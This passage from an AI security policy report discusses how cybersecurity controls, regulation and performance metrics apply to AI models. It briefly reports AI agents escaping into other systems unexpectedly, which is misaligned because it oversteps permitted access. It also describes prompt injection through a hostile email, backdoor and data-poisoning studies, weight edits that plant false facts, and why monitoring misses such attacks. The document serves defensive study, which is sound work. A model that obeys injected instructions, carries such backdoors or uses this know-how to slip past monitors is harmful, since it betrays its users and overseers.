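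Under Identify, staff use the inventory to see which mailboxes the assistant could reach when the attack began. The inventory needs regular updates, because suppliers keep adding AI features to existing products, as Megas and colleagues point out. A calendar tool that gained an assistant in its last update might have access to the same mailboxes without the security team knowing.

The separate credentials under Protect limit the damage. If 10,000 customers' assistants shared one credential, an attacker who stole it could reach 10,000 mailboxes. With separate credentials, a stolen one gives access to a single mailbox, and only until it expires. Separate credentials don't stop the hostile email from working on the customer who received it, because that customer's assistant is authorized to open the mailbox.

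Detection also depends on how the assistant logs in. Giving it its own identity lets staff tell its records apart from the customer's. If it logs in with the customer's password instead, the records will show the customer forwarding the contracts.

When the alert arrives, Megas and colleagues advise reducing the model's access to data, tools or networks, looking for the problem in the logs, and restoring a stable version. Staff should also record the model version, its settings and the dataset behind it, or they may be unable to reproduce what happened. The profile describes containment methods as unchanged for AI but more important, because an incident caused by an AI system can unfold faster than people can react. The company may therefore want the switch to work automatically for the clearest alerts, even though a few customers will lose the assistant for an hour by mistake.

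Recovery is the least helpful function here, because nobody can take back the contracts and the previous version of the model would probably follow the instructions in the same email. Restoring a clean backup would help much more if an attacker had altered the model or its settings. In this case, recovery mostly means telling the customer, changing any passwords that were in the contracts, and keeping the assistant read-only until the company has tested a better safeguard.

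### Where ordinary controls fit

Access control applies to AI almost unchanged. Model weights are files, so a company can use existing SP 800-53 controls to restrict who opens them, require multi-factor authentication and make two people approve any copy. Megas and colleagues rate protecting stored data as a high priority for AI systems but recommend the same encryption and backups as for other software. The backups should include validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files.

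Existing logging practices also apply to AI systems, with some additions. The logs should include settings that affect the system's answers, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. A basic check that logging was switched on might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor systems sooner.

On checking suppliers, the draft takes its usual position that AI makes the work more important but does not change how to do it. AI companies depend on others for chips, cloud services, software and data, so they have more suppliers to check than most software companies. Megas and colleagues' one substantial addition is that a company should take the supply of data as seriously as the supply of software. A contract might require a data vendor to disclose where the material came from and to help during an incident. The vendor of the outdated image software that let Hacktron into OpenAI's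 forum would fall under the existing rules.

Network separation also suits AI systems, and the leaky test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic show what happens without it. The long-standing remedy is to block all outgoing traffic except what the system needs, then check that the block works. The check has to be more demanding for AI because a capable agent may look for gaps that an ordinary program would never find.

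### Flaws without a patch

Conventional security depends heavily on developers correcting faulty code and users installing the patches. SP 800-53 covers this in control SI-2, flaw remediation. This control works for the software around a model, but a flaw in what the model has learned has no faulty line to correct, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together. The developer usually has to train the model further and check whether the flaw goes away.

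Megas and colleagues acknowledge in their entry on resilience (PR.IR-03) that reverting to an earlier version of a model does not help if that version shares the flaw, and that building a resistant model may take considerable work. In their entry on managing changes (ID.RA-07), they add that even a small change can create risks that nobody could have foreseen. Companies usually assess the impact of a change before making it, but with a model, staff may have to make the change and test the result to find out what it does. A company can roughly preserve the usual order by testing a copy that has no access to customers.

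Until a better model is ready, the developer can put a filter in front of the old one. Unlike a correct patch, which stops every attempt to use a flaw, a filter stops only some. If a filter catches 90% of hostile messages and an attacker sends 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower if the messages resembled each other, and higher if the attacker learned from each failure. A filter is still worth having, but a company shouldn't record the flaw as fixed.

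### Data that can act as instructions

Most security controls for input rely on a clear difference between data and commands. SI-10, the input validation control in SP 800-53, calls for software to check that input has the expected form, so a date field rejects anything that isn't a date. Attackers who typed database commands into ordinary forms were once a serious problem, which programmers largely solved by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately.

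A language model doesn't separate instructions from data as firmly. The company's instructions, the customer's request and the attacker's email all reach it as text, and it may treat any part of that text as an instruction. Input validation can't fix this by checking the form of an email, because a legitimate email may contain almost anything, including instructions. Training can make a model better at ignoring instructions it shouldn't follow, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

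Megas and colleagues describe a related difficulty in controlling an AI system's output (PR.DS-10). In their example, the owner of a service that sends fixed queries to a conventional database can tightly control what it returns, but if the service uses AI to search by meaning, its output is harder to predict. They conclude that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access while in use.

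That conclusion suggests that the model should receive only data that the person asking may see. The clinic's chatbot follows this rule because it can access only the record of the patient who has logged in. The rule is harder to apply to the email assistant, because its customer may see the whole mailbox and the danger is that someone else will direct the assistant. The company therefore has to restrict what the assistant can do with the data, for example with the approval step for new addresses.

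### An unchanged file can still misbehave

Companies use checksums and signatures to verify software before they install it. SP 800-53 covers this under SI-7, on software and information integrity. A signature adds proof of who released the file, but like the hash check on open-weight models, it doesn't show how the model behaves.

Under Secure, Megas and colleagues treat the methods of verifying authenticity and integrity (ID.RA-09) as unchanged for AI, though more important because outsiders can see so little of a third party's tools. They are right about the model file but leave out the model's behaviour, which these methods can't verify. A signed program can also contain malicious code, but a reviewer can read its source code and check that the installed version matches it. Researchers can interpret parts of a neural network, but nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and certify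 that they contain nothing harmful.

A company with records of which data, code and settings produced a model's weights can investigate each of them, and an attacker has to corrupt one of those sources or the records themselves. These records are most useful to developers who train their own models. A company that downloads somebody else's model usually has to trust the publisher's account of its origins, so it should also test how the model behaves in the setting where it will be used and limit what it can do there.

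### Agents as users

The two main types of account holder in traditional access control are people and programs that do a fixed job. An AI agent logs in like a program but chooses its next step somewhat as an employee would, and it may do the same task differently each time.

Megas and colleagues want AI systems to have unique identities and credentials so that staff can trace an action to the system that took it (PR.AA-01). For agents that do security work, they recommend the same precautions as for privileged users, and credentials valid only in a given context and for a limited time. They also warn that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user normally lacks. A junior employee could then ask the agent for a salary list they have no permission to open, so the agent should check the employee's permissions as well as its own.

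SP 800-53 already has controls for service accounts, which can cover an agent's identity with few changes. Setting the agent's permissions is harder, because least privilege depends on knowing in advance what a job requires, and an assistant that handles "whatever comes in by email" has no obvious limit. A company can divide the job so that one agent reads and summarises, another drafts, and ordinary software sends the message once the customer agrees. This is less convenient, which may be why many companies don't do it.

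Separation of duties is also weaker among agents. It prevents one person from both requesting and approving a sensitive action, because two people are less likely to be dishonest or mistaken in the same way. But the same trick may well work on two copies of the same model. A company that has one agent approve another's actions should at least use different models, and should require a person's approval for actions it can't reverse.

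### Ordinary software or something new?

Some security specialists think AI needs only the discipline applied to ordinary software, while others think it needs new controls. The draft profile offers a rough way to measure this disagreement, because Megas and colleagues write "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in the entries where they found nothing particular to AI. The table counts the Secure entries for four of the six functions (identify, protect, detect and respond). The usual-practice column also includes one entry that makes the same point in other words.

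| Priority under Secure | Subcategories | Usual practice is enough | Something to add for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Moderate | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Foundational | 29 | 28 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 34 | 33 |

Half the entries support treating AI as ordinary software, but most of those are foundational, and almost all the high-priority entries add something specific to AI. This pattern may overstate the need for new controls, because the same people wrote the notes and set the priorities, and they may have rated an entry highly because AI changed it. Many of the additions also apply a familiar control to something new, such as backing up model versions. Only a few describe a problem that ordinary practice can't handle, such as a learned flaw that remains after the model is rolled back to an earlier version.

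The known attacks mostly support treating AI systems like ordinary software. Outdated third-party software, a stray access key, an open test network and missing logs all contributed to the incidents of 2026, and existing frameworks cover every one of them. An AI company would be wrong to neglect these weaknesses to work on exotic defences. This record is biased, though, because investigators find familiar failures more easily than corrupted behaviour in a model.

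The argument for new controls is that an attack can succeed even when conventional controls work. The example company could patch its servers, encrypt its weights and give every assistant its own identity, and the hostile email could still cause the assistant to forward the contracts to a supplier's address that the customer has used before but the attacker now controls. Every record would show an authorised agent using a permission it has. No password would have leaked and no software would have crashed, so a check of the company's conventional controls would find them all in order.

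Most companies should start with ordinary security practices, because these block the routes that attackers are known to use and limit the harm when a model misbehaves. Agents are the main exception, because their permissions and approval steps are hard to change once customers rely on them. A company should design these controls before launch, even if its other security work is unfinished.

The right balance also depends on whether a company can change the model. A firm that rents a chatbot for a clinic can't retrain it or inspect its weights, so nearly all its options are ordinary security measures, such as limiting the chatbot's access, keeping logs, and writing security duties into the contract. The developer that trained the model can work on its learned flaws and is often the only company that can. If the contract doesn't say which company handles such a flaw, each may assume the other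 is dealing with it.

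## National-security measures and their costs

A contract can settle who repairs a flaw in a rented chatbot, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service. Governments can offer help that companies can't buy, such as secret warnings about attackers, and can demand protection that no customer would insist on. The table lists six ways a state can treat AI companies as security assets, from lightest to heaviest.

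| Measure | What the company has to do | What the state provides |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | Pass on attacks and flaws it finds, and protect what it hears in return | Warnings about attackers, and legal protection for sharing |
| Voluntary standards and testing | Only what it has agreed to | Written standards and expert testers |
| Conditions on government contracts | Meet a security standard or lose the work | Revenue, and a review of its defences |
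| Critical-infrastructure status | Whatever the law attached to the status demands, often incident reports | Priority help in an emergency |
| Binding security rules | Submit a security plan, admit inspectors and fix what they find | Standards, inspections and test attacks |
| Clearances and classified facilities | Vet and monitor staff, and keep sensitive work in approved buildings | Background checks, secret intelligence and perhaps the buildings |

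### From shared warnings to classified buildings

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that the US government has intelligence and security experience that would help AI companies protect their models. The companies can help the government in return, because they are often the first to see an attack. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law lets them share, and need to know when information they give an agency could become public.

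Fear of punishment discourages reporting too. Heiding and Inglis point to Singapore, which keeps its incident-response teams outside the security and defence ministries, and to Australia, whose cyber agency has no power to enforce the law.

US testing of new models is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), every major US developer had agreed by May to some government testing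 before release. These tests mostly measure what a model can do, so a model could go through them even if its weights were stored on a badly protected server.

Heiding and Inglis would require companies, as a condition of federal contracts, to ensure that no employee can access the most sensitive model weights alone. This would bind only companies that want federal contracts. Companies that complied would also face less legal liability.

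The effect of critical-infrastructure status depends on the law behind it. Heiding and Inglis want Congress to give AI and its supply chains this status, which they expect would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set and enforce minimum security requirements. Experience with the chemical industry suggests that the status alone would not give CISA this power. The industry has the status, but CISA could enforce security requirements at high-risk chemical plants only under a separate law, and lost that power when the law expired in 2023.

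Binding rules would apply to every developer above a threshold. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a law that sorts models into three tiers by the number of calculations used to train them. Above 10²⁶ calculations, a developer would need a security plan that could stop attacks by states, and would face regular audits and test attacks by government hackers. Below 10²³, it would only register the model and certify that it had basic controls. All covered developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours.

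The worst failures would bring a fine of $10 million plus, for example, $5 million a day until the company fixed them. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days, so a rich company might prefer to pay rather than fix the failure. The regulator's power to halt training would probably be a stronger deterrent.

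A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with an eighth of the calculations. The new model would be just as capable but would fall into the middle tier.

One of the stricter proposals, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal clearance and continuous security training, and the government would audit the data centres. The proposal would leave low-risk models unregulated.

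A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would give the state more of the work. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. The government would also own data centres built to SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would start with small pilot sites that only run finished models. The aim is to have the defences ready before anyone decides whether to require them, so most of the programme would not slow companies down at first.

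### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how US regulators and industry bodies make organisations protect chemicals, electricity grids, nuclear plants, classified information, defence data, health records and payment cards. They count seven such regimes, although one of their lists includes an eighth, for cloud services that federal agencies use. They also held 17 interviews in early 2025, relatively few of them with people who worked at AI companies at the time.

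Some of the regimes protect a shared system from its weakest member, since one careless utility can destabilise a whole grid. Others protect data that patients or the government have handed over. The chemical and nuclear rules deal with disasters that would hurt outsiders more than the company, and harm of this kind is also the main worry about stolen AI models.

Organisations often say they comply when they don't. In the early years of HIPAA, the US law on health records, the government relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures. The Department of Defense likewise let contractors vouch for their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI company's claim to have reached a security level also deserves caution.

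Inspections need enough inspectors. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the responsible office had 60 investigators, or about one for every 16,000 organisations. Inspections of AI developers would be easier to staff. If a law covered a dozen leading developers, 60 inspectors would be enough to assign five to each. The inspectors would need rare skills, though, and the government would be competing with the developers to hire them.

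Poor checks can be worse than none, because they reassure people. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some tools for scanning shops' payment systems missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still got certificates. The scheme for approving cloud services had a different problem. Its backlog grew so long that some federal agencies used unapproved services.

An industry body can write good standards but may struggle to enforce them. For years, North American electricity companies had voluntary reliability standards, and some didn't fully follow them. The body that ran the standards asked for legal backing, and in 2005 it got the power to penalise companies. The Frontier Model Forum would probably face the same problem if it tried to enforce standards on its members.

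Security rules can prescribe exact measures or set goals. An exact rule, such as "two people must approve every copy of the weights", is easy to check but can turn security into box-ticking. A goal, such as "keep foreign intelligence services from copying the weights", leaves room for better methods but needs skilled inspectors to judge whether a plan is good enough. Mitch and colleagues suggest exact rules for basic controls and goals for defence against states. Goals may also stay useful for longer. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

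Mitch and colleagues judge that government-enforced rules would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden. They rank contract conditions second on security, followed by industry certification and then self-regulation. But they could not find enough public data to determine which regimes made organisations more secure. Their study is therefore good evidence about how to get organisations to follow rules, but weaker evidence that following them keeps attackers out.

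### What the law requires in December 2026

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Most laws now in force follow this pattern. They require a company to write down how it protects its models but rarely specify how strong the protection must be.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

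The Act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice gives some guidance. Developers who sign it must name the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, which is roughly what SL3 covers. Whether to plan for states depends on which other attackers the company expects. The code also asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

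AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares state laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026).

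SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A spy who copied a model and used it quietly might therefore cause no reportable incident in California, although a company that had signed the code would have to report the same theft in Europe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft bill drops the state laws' requirement of actual harm.

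No general federal law sets security standards for AI developers. The White House has an accord with the main companies, but it is nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and may do little to prevent theft.

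Defence procurement rules bind contractors, but they protect the government's information more than the contractors' own models. The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to safeguard sensitive defence data on their own networks. After the 2019 audits, the US Department of Defense created a certification scheme that requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment to win work. An AI company's commercial weights would normally fall outside these rules because they aren't defence data.

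The approved cloud services that civilian agencies use leave a similar gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer can offer its model to agencies through such a service without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds the model. An attacker who plants a backdoor during development could then reach the government through a certified cloud service. Congress responded to part of this problem in its defence authorisation act for 2026 by directing the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for AI contractors and build it into procurement rules.

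Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation does not cover AI developers as such. It gave data-centre operators closer contact with the security agencies and priority help in an emergency, but no new legal duties. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to add such duties for larger sites. The United States had 16 critical-infrastructure sectors when Heiding and Inglis made their proposal in March 2026. AI was not one of them, though the information technology and communications sectors covered much of what AI companies use.

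### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also impose civil penalties and let states pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

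The features Hashim and colleagues single out concern what a model might do, not whether someone could steal it. Inspectors inside a company might notice a forgotten copy of the weights, but only if their job included looking for one. An approval step could make theft more attractive by keeping finished models unreleased for longer. Any law that makes companies hold models back should therefore also regulate how they store them.

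Two other bills deal more directly with security agencies and theft. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could aid cyberattacks or the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would require developers to report stolen weights, or unauthorised access to them, to the Commerce Department within seven days. This would close the gap in California's law, and it might be the least burdensome useful step on the list. It would also help researchers estimate how often thefts occur, which nobody outside the companies can do well now.

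An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to publish their security procedures and submit to independent audits. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also renew a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share information about attacks.

None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are opportunities for bipartisan laws, but their scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president will still have to sign them.

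### The case for compulsion

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more to secure their systems and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Free Press Journal (2026) reports her remarks and Brianna Rosen's judgment that OpenAI and Anthropic are below SL3. Rosen wants the government more involved and says companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

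The economic argument is that a company bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $300 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the measure would save the developer $100 million and society as a whole $1 billion. The developer won't buy it, even though the measure is worth buying for society. In a starker case from IFP, a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a war, and the developer's profits don't suffer at all in peacetime.

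Two rival companies might each accept a month's delay to secure their models if the other did the same, but neither wants to go first. A common rule solves this problem among American companies, but it doesn't bind their rivals in China. The most serious objection to the rule is therefore that it slows research.

Companies also lack the state's secret information about who is targeting them. This is a good reason for the state to share more, but by itself a weak reason for compulsion, since companies could accept warnings voluntarily. It supports compulsion only where companies get the warnings and still don't act, or where a regulator needs secret information to decide how strong the defences should be.

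Some evidence suggests that companies will act without a law. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Amodei was also calling for legislation, and Anthropic had admitted in August that no leading developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic's delay doesn't show that its rivals will show similar restraint, or that Anthropic will continue to if they don't.

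### How far a narrower rule would help

Much of the opposition is to broad rules, and a law could be much narrower than Arnold's classified laboratories. It could apply only to the largest developers and only to the weights of their most capable closed models. It would specify the class of attacker that the weights must withstand and leave most of the methods to the company, and inspectors would check compliance. Companies would report thefts in confidence, and only people with access to the weights would need vetting.

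Such a rule would still slow research, but less than one that also restricted access to methods and kept all researchers off the internet. Rosen's list of necessary changes includes isolating systems from outside networks and limiting what employees can see, which would hinder researchers every day.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely theft is. Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rivals by 26 weeks, and a theft would wipe out the lead. If the chance of theft is 50%, the company's expected lead is 13 weeks. A six-week delay for security cuts the lead to 20 weeks, so it increases the expected lead only if it also cuts the chance of theft below 35%. If the chance of theft was only 20% before the delay, the expected lead was already 20.8 weeks, and even perfect security couldn't make up for the delay.

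This calculation leaves out that the same defences would protect later models and keep weights away from criminals as well as rivals. But it does show why people who agree about China can disagree about regulation. The more likely someone thinks theft is, the longer a delay they should accept.

A rule that covered only the largest developers would meet most of the objection about small firms. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees told officials that existing rules on classified and defence data kept them out of government work, according to Mitch and colleagues. They often have no security staff, and system upgrades, assessments and training take a larger share of their revenue than of a big company's. A draft bill from Anthropic takes the narrower approach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it applies only to developers of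 very large models whose AI business exceeds $500 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

If a security rule covers only large companies, attackers can go through a small supplier. The rule should therefore cover anyone who holds a protected model's weights, however small. The large developer could pay for its suppliers' security or avoid giving them the weights.

Secrecy is a harder problem because, if a government classifies models, outside researchers can't easily test them and the public may never learn about failures like those of July 2026. Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, still thinks transparency can't protect AI companies from spies. He is probably right about weights and unpublished methods, since publishing them would give spies what they want to steal. But test results and incident reports can usually stay public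 without helping a thief much. A law limited to protecting weights would not restrict outside testing, and it could include the protections that Mitch and colleagues propose for employees who report violations.

Vetting may most affect researchers born abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that much of the top research talent comes from China, and describes a system that would require staff to pass a polygraph and then accept continual monitoring. Spies are rare, so even a fairly good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company of 2,000 has five spies, and a test catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 200 honest employees. If investigators then look harder at those with family in China, the burden falls mainly on that group.

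Vetting only the staff who can access the weights would reduce these numbers. If that meant 50 people, the same test would wrongly flag about five. Rules that apply to everyone would help more. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, the NSA began requiring two authorised people to sign off on sensitive decisions, a safeguard that doesn't depend on guessing who is disloyal. Companies might still discriminate informally, so the law should ban decisions based on birthplace and give rejected employees a way to appeal.

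The objection about state power became less hypothetical in June 2026, when the export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Mills reports that the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to access them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and that the company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans on short notice. Two weeks later, the department exempted about 100 trusted organisations from the limits on one model, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the order as an example of the control the US government can exert over any AI company.

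A government with that power could use it to protect the public, but also to favour an obliging company or punish a critical one. Access also creates a security risk, because each agency that receives an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it, and US intelligence agencies have had serious breaches. Executive Order 14409 partly reflects this risk by subjecting government access to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements.

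Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The danger would have to be near and foreseeable, and great enough to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a high bar. A judge is still a useful check, but a hearing may take too long if an attacker is already copying the weights. For such cases, a law could let officials order a company to disconnect the affected servers for a few days, and the order would then lapse unless a judge extended it.

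## Why good performance can hide a compromise

Before a judge or a company can disconnect compromised servers, someone has to notice the compromise. Staff most often check performance metrics, such as accuracy, speed, uptime and error rate. Good results on these metrics are evidence that a system is doing its usual job, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it or stolen from it.

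### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Performance metrics average a system's results over the inputs its owner expects.
2. An attacker can steal from a system without changing any output, or can change its outputs only on a few chosen inputs.
3. A compromised system can therefore have normal metrics, so normal metrics do not show that a system is sound.

Most benchmarks give a model a fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right. A compromise can leave that score unchanged. Theft is the simplest example, because copying a model's weights doesn't change its answers. Rivals who distil a model get correct answers to their questions, so their traffic appears in the company's records as successful use.

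The Cipher Brief goes further, claiming that manipulated models work normally in most circumstances and that traditional security monitoring can hardly detect the change. The argument here covers only performance metrics, and poor results on them can still reveal an attack.

The more likely an attack is to disturb a system's performance figures, the more reassuring normal figures are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised a system, and that an uncompromised system has normal figures 98% of the time. Seeing normal figures lowers the 5% only to about 4.9% if an attack would leave them normal 95% of the time, but to about 0.05% if it would leave them normal 1% of the time.

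### A backdoor in one request out of 100,000

Suppose the example company's email assistant handles 10 million requests a day, and an attacker has planted a backdoor whose trigger appears in one request out of 100,000. Let *r* be the share of requests with the trigger, *a* the accuracy a clean model would have on them, and *b* the accuracy of the backdoored model on them. If the model behaves as before on everything else, its overall accuracy falls by

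*r*(*a* − *b*)

The drop in accuracy can't be more than *r*, because *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0. Here *r* is 0.00001, so accuracy falls by at most 0.001 percentage points. A model that was right 90% of the time would still be right at least 89.999% of the time.

If staff grade 10,000 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, which is 300 times the largest drop the backdoor could cause. Staff would have to grade about 3.6 billion requests, almost a year of traffic, to shrink the standard error to half that drop.

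Meanwhile, the backdoor would operate 100 times a day. The 10,000 graded requests have about a 10% chance of including at least one trigger, and the resulting failure would be hard to distinguish from the 1,000 or so ordinary mistakes. A standard benchmark would probably contain no triggers, since the attacker can choose one that doesn't appear in it.

### Which attacks change the figures

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. It sorts attacks mainly by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy, which here includes the model's confidentiality. For generative AI it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions. It also sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by what the attacker controls, such as training data or web pages that a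 model will read.

| Attack | Goal | What it does | Likely effect on usual metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Bad training data makes the model worse at everything | Large fall in accuracy |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Special inputs make the model use more time and power | Slower answers, higher costs |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Bad training data causes errors on a few chosen inputs | Little or none |
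| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Bad training data makes the model misbehave when it sees a trigger | Little or none |
| Indirect prompt injection | Any of the three | A model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | Often none, sometimes delays |
| Model extraction | Privacy | The attacker learns about the model from its answers | Perhaps more traffic |
| Jailbreak | Misuse | A user gets an answer that the developer meant to block | Little or none |

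Vassilev and colleagues say that standard metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, because it makes a model much less accurate. Those metrics can miss targeted and backdoor poisoning, which by definition affect only a small set of inputs. Their taxonomy doesn't cover attacks on the underlying computers, such as copying the weights from a server, because these fall under ordinary cybersecurity.

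### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples that a model will learn from. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where they can't vouch for every author. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

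Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

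The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poison. This result directly supports the second premise, because the same models had a working backdoor and normal benchmark scores.

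The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a leading commercial model. Its largest model was over 200 times smaller than Kimi K3, and producing gibberish is simpler than, say, stealing files when a certain company's name appears. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German. The attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters.

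Evidence from medical models is less clear on whether poisoning leaves benchmark scores unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* compares versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and poisoned data about vaccines, drugs and medical tests. It describes their benchmark scores as similar, but some differ by more than chance would usually explain. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the version fine-tuned on poisoned drug data scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart.

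A hospital that bought the poisoned version would have no clean counterpart to compare it with. The clean version fine-tuned on data about medical tests scored 61.6% on the same benchmark, so a score of 61.2% would not look suspicious. On another benchmark, MedQA, the version fine-tuned on poisoned data about medical tests did slightly better than its clean counterpart.

An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its weights instead of tampering with its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false medical facts, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. A general medical exam would catch such an edit only if it included a question about the altered fact.

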